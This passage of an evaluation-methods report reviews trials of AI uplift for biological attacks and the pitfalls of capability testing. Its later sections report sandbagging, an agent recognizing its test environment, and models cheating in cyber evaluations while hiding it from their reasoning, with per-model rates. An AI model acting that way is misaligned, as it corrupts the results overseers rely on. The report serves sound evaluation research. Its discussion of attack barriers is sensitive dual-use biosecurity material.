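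An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group's 6.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days rather than three, which may have helped, or the difference may be chance. A gap of one critical failure between two groups of ten people isn't a reliable sign that one model is more dangerous than the other.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan something new and catastrophic, with no comparison group working without the model. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model would elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea without objecting. Two months later, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about new weapons for Mythos 5 but called it "a much less clear judgment" than before. That September, MCNAIR urged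 the company to run larger trials with people in its outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

### Novices with several models

The study by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley offers the strongest support for the view that models help beginners. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices and gave some access to several models from the first half of 2025. The rest had the internet without AI features. Participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

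After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to a little over 17 percent with them, an increase of about three and a half times. The main reported result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure appears to be a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. The effect is large on either measure, and the whole interval is well above 1.

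| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Novices using models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The best models working alone usually did better than novices using models, so many participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. The models were ordinary released products, yet nearly 90 percent of the participants who used them gave no indication that the safeguards had been hard to get past.

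The comparisons with experts depend on only ten people, who had no science background and did all the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. The other 47 participants had science backgrounds, could program, and typically did one coding task each. Most of the ten were staff, and some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been much better at using AI than an average beginner.

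The study also found no benefit on the task that most resembles planning. On a long virology design exercise, people without models scored 58.2 percent and people with them scored a statistically similar 53.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. An error also kept participants from seeing part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. The explanation about the paper is plausible, and would mean that much of the models' value lies in finding the right source. But models may also help less with a long design than with a short question, and one flawed exercise isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

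### The Beam trial

Reflection AI ran its trial before releasing Beam as an open-weight model. It recruited 20 people with no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, which was already available. Participants had five hours to write a laboratory plan using only their assigned model, and an expert scored each plan on 14 weighted items.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been 1.1.

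Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference wasn't statistically significant, yet it concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion, because every participant used a model. If people with only the internet would also have scored zero, the Kimi user's 56 points might reflect uplift from the model. The trial does help show whether Beam would be more useful to an attacker than a model that was already public, and on that narrower question the result is mildly reassuring.

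The person who scored 56 deserves more attention than the two averages. With one success in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. A score of 56 isn't a working plan, but an attack needs only one capable person, so testers should give the best results at least as much weight as the typical ones.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Model | Participants | Compared with | Result for biology |
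|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Models of summer 2023 | 15 teams of three | Internet | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | Internet | At most mild uplift |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8–10 | Internet | Score of 63%, against 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Several from the first half of 2025 | 57 novices | Internet | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times higher |
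| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 28 biologists with doctorates | Internet and an older model | 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with the older model |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Unnamed, unreleased | 139 novices in biology | Internet search | No material uplift |
| Reflection AI, November 2026 | Beam | 20 novices | Another model | Median of zero in both groups |

Better models probably explain much of the change after 2024. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025), which compares the company's results with RAND's, gives this explanation. The best evidence for it is from Anthropic's 2025 trial, where people with Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than people with Sonnet 4 on the same task and under the same rubric.

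But newer models don't always produce larger effects. Amazon's trial was ten times the size of most others and found no material uplift in biology a year after Anthropic had found a large gain. The unnamed model in Amazon's trial may have been weaker at biology. The task was also harder in some ways. The imaginary attacker worked alone with $7,500, and participants had six hours for a first plan instead of two days. Amazon's rule also required an improvement both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones, while Anthropic measured only plans written from scratch.

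Participants' skill affects the results. Beam's novices knew so little that most scored zero, and a test that nearly everyone fails can't distinguish a useless model from a fairly useful one. Anthropic's biologists could follow and correct a model's advice, but they also knew more to begin with. A single trial can't represent both groups, and averaging the trials would be worse because they measured different things on different scales.

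### Do experts reward fluent writing?

Language models write confident, well-organized prose, and a busy expert may give a high score to a plan that just sounds competent. A trial could then appear to show uplift when the model has improved only the writing.

Graders usually aren't told who used AI, and in Amazon's study staff also removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" from the plans. The graders were told not to mark a plan down for using brief bullet points if it covered the necessary steps. These measures help, but an expert who has read enough AI-generated text may still recognize it.

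Amazon's results are better evidence than its precautions that graders weren't mainly responding to style. If polished writing had been enough to raise scores, the model should have produced material uplift for all four kinds of weapon, but it did so for only one. In at least one domain, some scores also moved significantly in opposite directions depending on whether people used the model to write a plan or to revise one, which would be strange if the scores mainly reflected style.

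Zhang and colleagues' results are even harder to explain by fluency. On the Virology Capabilities Test, participants chose from a list of statements, so good prose couldn't raise their scores, yet their accuracy rose from 5.1 to 27.7 percent. On tests with written answers, people with models wrote about 38 words more per answer than people without, and slightly less clearly. This rules out fluency as the source of the gains on those tests, but experts grading a 20-page plan might still be swayed by it.

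Counting critical failures also limits the problem, since good writing can't save a plan that contains a fatal error, but the expert still has to notice the error. One specialist who tested Mythos Preview warned that the model may seem most helpful in the fields a user knows least about, because the user is worst at spotting mistakes there. A grader who is an expert in one stage of an attack could have the same trouble when judging the other stages.

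Testers could check this directly by having a model rewrite the internet-only plans in its own style, without changing the content, and seeing whether the scores go up. This would cost very little compared with the trial itself.

### What "end-to-end" means on paper

In these trials, an end-to-end result is at most a coherent plan that experts think might work, and often it is less. Amazon's participants planned most of an attack but were told in advance which weapon and target to use. Anthropic's 2025 trial covered acquiring a weapon, while its 2026 protocol trial and Reflection AI's trial covered only laboratory work. "End-to-end" in the 2026 protocol trial means from the start to the finish of one procedure.

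Gupta and colleagues describe their experts' judgments as "projective rather than empirically grounded", and the same is true of every trial that grades plans. An expert can often be confident that a plan will fail, because one impossible step is enough to make it fail. It is much harder to justify confidence that a plan will succeed, because the expert has to be right about every step and about the person carrying it out. Low scores on these tests are therefore more trustworthy than high ones, at least for the particular plan being graded.

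A real attacker with months to spare could also correct a bad plan, while a test participant has only five hours. But the attacker has to carry out the plan, and a written plan doesn't show whether its author can do any of the steps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a physical laboratory and found that access to models didn't improve their results on the main task.

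## Whether help on paper becomes success in the laboratory

The usual reply to evidence that AI models help people write plans for biological attacks is that a better plan may matter little if its author can't carry it out. This reply depends on three claims: that producing a dangerous pathogen takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that written instructions don't convey; that a beginner can't acquire this skill alone in a reasonable time; and that a model can neither teach it nor make it unnecessary. If any of these claims is false, better planning could lead to more successful attacks.

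*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 post by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes how researchers often divide tacit knowledge. "Somatic" knowledge is muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgment that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. "Communal" knowledge is spread across a team. A model seems most likely to help with expert judgment that somebody did write down, perhaps in an obscure forum, and least likely to help with muscle memory.

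### Writing a protocol that could work

AISI has tested the last step before laboratory work, writing the protocol. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group with only the internet.

Odds are successes divided by failures, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean that they were nearly five times as likely to succeed. If 5 percent of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, it would mean that about 20 percent did with a model, or four times as many. If 50 percent of the internet group did, it would mean about 82 percent with a model, only 1.6 times as many. AISI gives neither the success rates nor the number of participants, so readers can't tell which case is closer. The benefit is clear either way, since even the bottom of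 the interval is well above 1.

AISI scores protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. It also tested some protocols in a laboratory to see whether the scores were reliable. This is better evidence than expert opinion alone, but a feasible protocol is one that a competent person could follow, and the person who wrote it with a model's help may not have the skill to do so.

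Models can also help after the work has started. On AISI's questions about experiments that have gone wrong, experts scored 44 percent and the best systems scored almost 90 percent higher than that. In mid-2025, models also began outperforming experts on questions that include photographs, for example of bacteria growing in a dish. Still, AISI says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that researchers with doctorates give.

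AISI bases its finding that models help novices succeed at hard laboratory work on its internal studies. In these, novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI doesn't report how many people took part or how a group without models did. It is also unclear whether heavier use led to success, because people who are making progress with an experiment have more to ask about.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

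Published laboratory trials are rare. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. The participants tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a routine procedure that takes about three days. Each person could try twice.

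| Result | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If the model made no difference, there would still be a 50% chance of the o1 group being at least this far ahead after two attempts. Experts also gave brief help to anyone in either group who got stuck, which probably reduced the measured difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, only that the results are consistent with uplift.

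Their observations are more useful than the counts. In preparatory sessions, an earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but users found that reading its long answers slowed their work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone can finish without AI. That makes a very large benefit from AI easy to see, but the task can also be too hard for both the group with AI and the group without it, as it was in the Beam trial and in a much larger trial in the summer of 2025.

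### The Active Site trial

The research nonprofit Active Site ran its trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. About four-fifths were undergraduates, half were from biology-related fields, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

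The five tasks in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* together modeled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Participants got objectives but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

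The main outcome, which Active Site registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models managed it and five without. The table combines these figures with the rates for single tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
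| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The success rate on the main outcome with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The difference between the rates is more informative. An approximate calculation from the published counts suggests that models are unlikely to have added more than about seven percentage points. Active Site had planned the trial assuming a gain of about 22 points, from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, and the results are fairly good evidence against a gain of that size. But seven more successes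 per hundred determined novices could still matter a lot if the skill were dangerous.

The trial had too few successes to reliably detect a smaller effect. Active Site calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant in the full groups. Growing cells came closest (*p* = 0.059), on a test that looked only for a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62 percent of those without, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). That comparison is less trustworthy because people dropped out after random assignment, and those who stayed may have differed between the groups. People with models also succeeded at growing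 cells about six days sooner.

Active Site then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that it chose after seeing the data. It estimated that AI models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though slightly fewer people with AI models finished them, because the calculation also uses results from the other tasks. Participants with AI models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Active Site tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people took all the steps, and a group that gets ahead early in a task will tend to stay ahead. A fair reading of these results is that AI models probably gave a modest benefit.

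A few people seem to have been unusually good at this work. In the internet group, 12 percent produced the virus, which required growing cells first, and 18 percent assembled the DNA. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, only about 2 percent would have done both, but 6.6 percent did. The average result is therefore a poor guide to how the most able novices perform, and there were too few of them in either group to tell how much models helped them.

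Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which supports the view that some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became somewhat less confident in how much the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped. AISI found that heavier use of models predicted success. Active Site didn't find this, at least for growing cells, but its estimate was in the same direction and imprecise (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73), so the two findings don't really conflict.

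The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied the equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But participants had only 156 hours and couldn't study at home, which made it harder.

Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the result surprised most specialists and forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Righetti also noted that developers released four new frontier models during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

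### Wrong advice in the transcripts

When novices fail at a task despite help from an AI model, they may lack skill, or the model may have given them the wrong instructions. The original analysis suggested that skill was the problem in the DNA task. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for the task and 56 of those seemed to have asked for the right ones, yet only 12 succeeded in the laboratory.

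In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that many people had requested several components, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. They recounted, using what each person did in their last attempt:

| Stage of the DNA task | People with models |
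|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people, rather than 56, began the hands-on work with a choice that could have succeeded. Their success rate was 41 percent, about twice what the original count implied. The 31 people who used the wrong components or method failed at a step that can be worked out on a computer, without manual skill. Models should be good at this sort of step, but the models of mid-2025 often gave bad advice on it. They also did poorly with the vague questions that beginners ask.

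Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If that is right, the trial's failure to find a significant difference may reflect the limits of the models available that summer rather than a lasting barrier. If all 60 people had started with a workable choice and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32 percent of the whole group, compared with 18 percent in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who recognized good advice or corrected bad advice were likely to be more careful in the laboratory as well.

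The recount also contains good evidence that hands-on skill matters, since 17 of the 29 people who made a workable choice still failed. And the recount covers only one task. Producing the virus was just as hard for people with models as for people without them, and better advice about DNA wouldn't necessarily have made it easier.

Transcripts and notebooks can't show what people would have done with better advice. A newer model may answer an old question correctly, but a live participant might then have asked something different, made a new mistake or misunderstood the answer. The recount gives no matching figures for the internet group, so it can't establish whether the models caused the wrong choices or just failed to prevent them. Rodriguez and colleagues picked a step where they expected models to be useful. That was sensible for finding model errors, but it makes the step a poor guide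 to the rest of the work. Only a new trial, with new participants and current models, can measure how much the success rate has changed.

### How long do the skills take to learn?

SecureBio had already argued, a week before the reanalysis, that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Jia and colleagues say that people lump easy and hard skills together and so make the barrier look higher than it is. They estimate how long each kind takes to learn:

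| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common problems | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which are well documented, take weeks to learn and leave room for error. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who each year enter an international competition to engineer organisms.

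Those numbers show that the skills are teachable. They are weaker evidence that a person can learn the skills alone and in secret, because students have supervisors who notice when something goes wrong. The Active Site trial is a better test of that, and one of its results supports SecureBio's position. The organizers expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but 55 percent of the internet group met the standard within eight weeks, with no teacher and no AI.

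The best argument that laboratory skill remains a barrier is that an attacker has to do every step well enough in sequence, even if no single technique is very hard. When something fails for no obvious reason, the attacker can't ask an experienced colleague without raising suspicion. In the trial, more than 90 percent of both groups failed to complete the three core tasks, even with a working laboratory, the right supplies and no need to hide. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* lists specialized laboratory skill among three technical barriers that currently make one kind of attack by a lone individual "very unlikely."

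According to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programs, and probably terrorist groups as well. A beginner's few weeks of practice seem less alarming given that even governments with trained scientists had this trouble.

Active Site's volunteers had eight weeks, but a patient attacker could take years. An attacker could also use a model in place of a colleague. It is available at any hour and won't respond to signs of misuse unless its developer has built in safeguards. GovAI itself warns that future systems could weaken the barrier by coaching people through laboratory work.

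The disagreement is about whether the simplest dangerous route needs only basic skills. Lack of experience might delay an attacker by months if it does, or by years if the route needs expert judgment. SecureBio can't safely publish the details that would prove its claim, so outsiders have to take it partly on trust. The evidence available to them fits a middle position, in which inexperience is a real barrier for most beginners working alone for a couple of months, but not knowing what to do is becoming less of an obstacle as models improve.

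### Work that doesn't need hands

An attacker could also get by with less skill by leaving some of the work to machines or other people. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, responds to the objection that equipment and supplies are the "true" bottleneck by noting that automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck. In 2023, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* predicted that models would make laboratory robots easier to use, which could reduce the need for trained people.

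*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested the computer side of such work. An AI agent has to design DNA fragments that will fit together, complete a harder design task related to the safety checks on DNA orders, and write instructions for a liquid-handling robot. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience tried the same tasks without AI, with up to five hours for each. Every model tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, and some got perfect scores on the fragment and robot tasks.

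The comparison slightly favors the models because every task involved programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the human experts fell furthest behind on that part of the work. Only 9 to 13 experts did each task, and their average scores were between 20 and 33 percent. Models were weakest on the task related to safety checks, which has no published method to follow. Several of the newest models refused to attempt that task, so their scores on it don't measure their ability.

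Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory in June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the instructions, the robot carried them out, and the DNA came out correctly in all three attempts. The Active Site trial began the same month, but only 16 percent of its novices completed their DNA task with models of the same generation. The robot's job was much easier, because the experimenters supplied a standard kit with its instructions and told the model where everything was. A human assistant also passed error messages back to the model. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37 percent. Still, the robot did the careful liquid handling that a beginner would otherwise have to learn.

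*ABC-Bench* doesn't cover growing cells, producing a virus or working out why a living culture has died, and SecureBio calls it a "narrow slice" of what an attacker would need. Because its tasks are separate, it also doesn't test whether an agent could carry its own work from one stage to the next. RAND found a gap of this kind in a 2026 test of seven agents. The newsletter *Five things (July 2, 2026)* reports that many of them named the right biological software for a stated purpose about 80 percent of the time, but they all did worse when the same question was part of a realistic task.

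Specialized AI tools for biology might provide some of the expertise that general models lack, and their developers sometimes keep the code private to prevent misuse. In *ReproBAIT*, researchers from AISI and SecureBio tested whether AI agents could rebuild such tools without the code (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They gave each agent the training data and either the published paper or only its abstract. The agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access.

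All four agents roughly matched the simplest tool, which designs molecules, on the chosen measure. Claude Opus 5 also matched a tool that designs protein sequences, even when it had only the abstract. Attempts cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. If these results hold for other tools, withholding the code may offer little protection once the method and data are public. An agent that scores above 100 percent hasn't necessarily built a better tool, because it was optimizing for one measure that the original developers had no reason to concentrate on.

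No agent clearly reproduced the most complex of the three tools. Claude Opus 5 reached 60 percent of the original's score at best and averaged about 20 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100 percent, but by returning known protein structures instead of building a tool to generate new ones. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also found moderate evidence that agents remembered parts of the published tools from their training. Such memory would make them look better at rebuilding tools than they are, and it would help less with a tool whose code had never been public. The test had no laboratory stage, and a design that scores well on a computer can still fail when somebody tries to make it.

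## How a test can understate or overstate what a model can do

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of about 100 percent on the protein tool overstated its ability to rebuild one, because the model had returned known structures. Scores can also be too low, and both errors can affect the same test. In a hacking test with a small computing budget and no defenders, the budget lowers the model's score while the lack of defenders raises it, and readers can't tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

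Successes are usually easier to interpret than failures. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that if a model completes a task in the intended way, it can do at least that much. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or a task with a bug in it.

### Elicitation and computing budgets

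Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out a model's full ability. AISI warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether better tools or prompts would let a model solve more tasks, so it increasingly analyzes its test transcripts as well as counting successes.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it needs a tool to keep track of what it has already done. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used software that replaced the older part of each run with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens. Without such a tool, a model might waste a large token budget, and testers could wrongly conclude that it had reached the limit of its ability.

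Until late 2025, limiting a model's token budget made little difference to test results, because most models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. But in March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

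In an example from AISI, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, 100 million tokens would bring it to about 35 percent. Each gain costs twice as much as the one before, but the sums are still small. At the 50-million limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 hacking puzzles would cost about $3,600. Limiting tokens to save a few thousand dollars is hard to defend if officials will use the score to judge a threat to national security.

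The token budget also affects time horizons. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. If AISI's earlier trend, which doubled every 4.7 months, were steeper by the same proportion, it would double about every 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period.

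A fixed token cap can understate what a model can do because longer tasks need more tokens. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. The cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the most like a real attack. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

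Larger token budgets don't raise scores on every test. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. But on AISI's hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores understated what the models could do. Three of the five models the researchers compared on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens.

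AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, but somebody planning a biological attack on paper doesn't. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, letting models submit further answers added 25 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. Biological planning therefore may not improve with computing budget as quickly as hacking does, and a score that depends on feedback is a poor guide to what a model can do without it.

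Testers can avoid much of the problem by reporting scores at several budgets, so that readers can look at the low end for a poor, hurried attacker and at the high end for a state. A tester who uses only a few tasks could also easily miss a newer model's overall improvement. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set.

### Failing on purpose

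A model might also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this if it had learned in training that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions, or if its developer had trained it to fail such tasks. Usually it would first have to recognize that it was being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures. AISI had tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise it published in December 2025.

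Sandbagging can't explain a high score, and is mainly a concern when a model does much worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones that need the same skills, such as finding a bug in a program in order to repair it. Comparing the two is an easy check, although ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse, might also cause the gap.

### Leaked answers and cheating

If a test's answers are in a model's training data, the model may reproduce them. An agent with internet access can also look them up. CAISI searched the transcripts of its past tests and found that some models had looked up walkthroughs and answers to capture-the-flag puzzles online. An attacker can search the internet too, but most real companies' networks have no published walkthrough.

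AISI uses "cheating" more broadly, for any action that is outside a task's scope or against its rules and that a model takes to reach the goal by a shortcut. The word doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, although nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

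| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

These are rates of attempts, so they set a rough limit on how much cheating could inflate a score. If a model would solve 40 percent of its runs without cheating and tries to cheat in 14 percent, its score could rise to at most 54 percent, and only if every attempt worked in a run it would otherwise have failed. On a hard test where the model would solve 5 percent without cheating, the same rate of attempts could raise the score to 19 percent. The real limit may be somewhat higher, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

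Testers who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to score the run. Counting it as a success makes the score too high, but counting it as a failure may make it too low, because the model might have solved the task properly if the shortcut hadn't been there. The best solution is to close the shortcut and rerun the test, but testers often have little time before a model's release. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

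AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, none of the published results include a success obtained by undetected cheating. Reviewers may still have missed some cases, and nobody can count those. Asking the model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check, because models didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

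### Tests that models have outgrown

A saturated test is one that the best models nearly always pass. It still shows that they can do the tasks, but it can't show which model is better or how much more they can do. METR (2026) notes that many benchmarks based on human abilities stop being useful as models get very good.

Giving a model a larger token budget can make a test too easy to measure its ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI kept its cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated time horizons in May 2026, partly because removing the cap would have pushed success rates too high for a reliable estimate. The estimate made with the cap was too low.

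Harder tasks solve this problem only for a while. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so their success rates don't distinguish them. GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster and cheaper, so the two models can still be compared on time and cost.

### What twelve runs can establish

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy twelve times in twelve, but that doesn't prove its success rate is 100 percent. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of twelve successes in a row is *p*¹². Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

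*p*¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

This is a one-sided 95 percent lower bound. For twelve failures, the same calculation with 1 − *p* in place of *p* gives an upper bound of about 22 percent.

| Result | Bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 successes in 12 runs | At least 78% |
| 11 successes in 11 runs | At least 76% |
| No success in 5 runs | At most 45% |
| No success in 12 runs | At most 22% |
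| No success in 300 runs | At most 1% |

Twelve failures are not enough to call a model incapable, because its success rate could plausibly be as high as 22 percent, which would be very useful to an attacker who can try many targets. The extortionist in the earlier example made money at a rate of 1 percent. To rule out even that rate, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row. Those runs would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. A government could afford that for a few important tests, but not for every task and every new model.

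Some of AISI's published samples are smaller than twelve. Its April 2026 results for The Last Ones include only five runs each at the full 100 million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex. None of the runs finished, so the upper bound on each model's success rate is 45 percent. That is not a realistic estimate, because AISI also counted completed steps, and even Claude Opus 4.6, which did better than all three, averaged only 16 of the 32. When there are few runs, partial progress can be much more informative than the number of complete successes.

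These bounds account only for luck between runs under the same conditions. All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were on the same network, so they sample only one corporate network. If AISI had chosen twelve real companies at random, copied their networks and seen the model take over each copy, 78 percent would be a lower bound on its success rate across similar copies. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* likewise argues that a score on a set of questions supports statistical predictions about other questions from the same set, but that it is unclear how well the score carries over to a different context.

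A change of environment could move the true success rate well outside either bound. Thesis9 notes that Zero Energy had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A thousand more runs would tighten the bound but wouldn't measure how the model would do against defenders. A new version of the model would also need a new test. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial site, which the earlier version had never done, and AISI points out that such jumps can happen without a new release.

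### When a realistic test reaches real people

A real attacker can use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. AISI therefore used to give agents open internet access in its cyber tests. It also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

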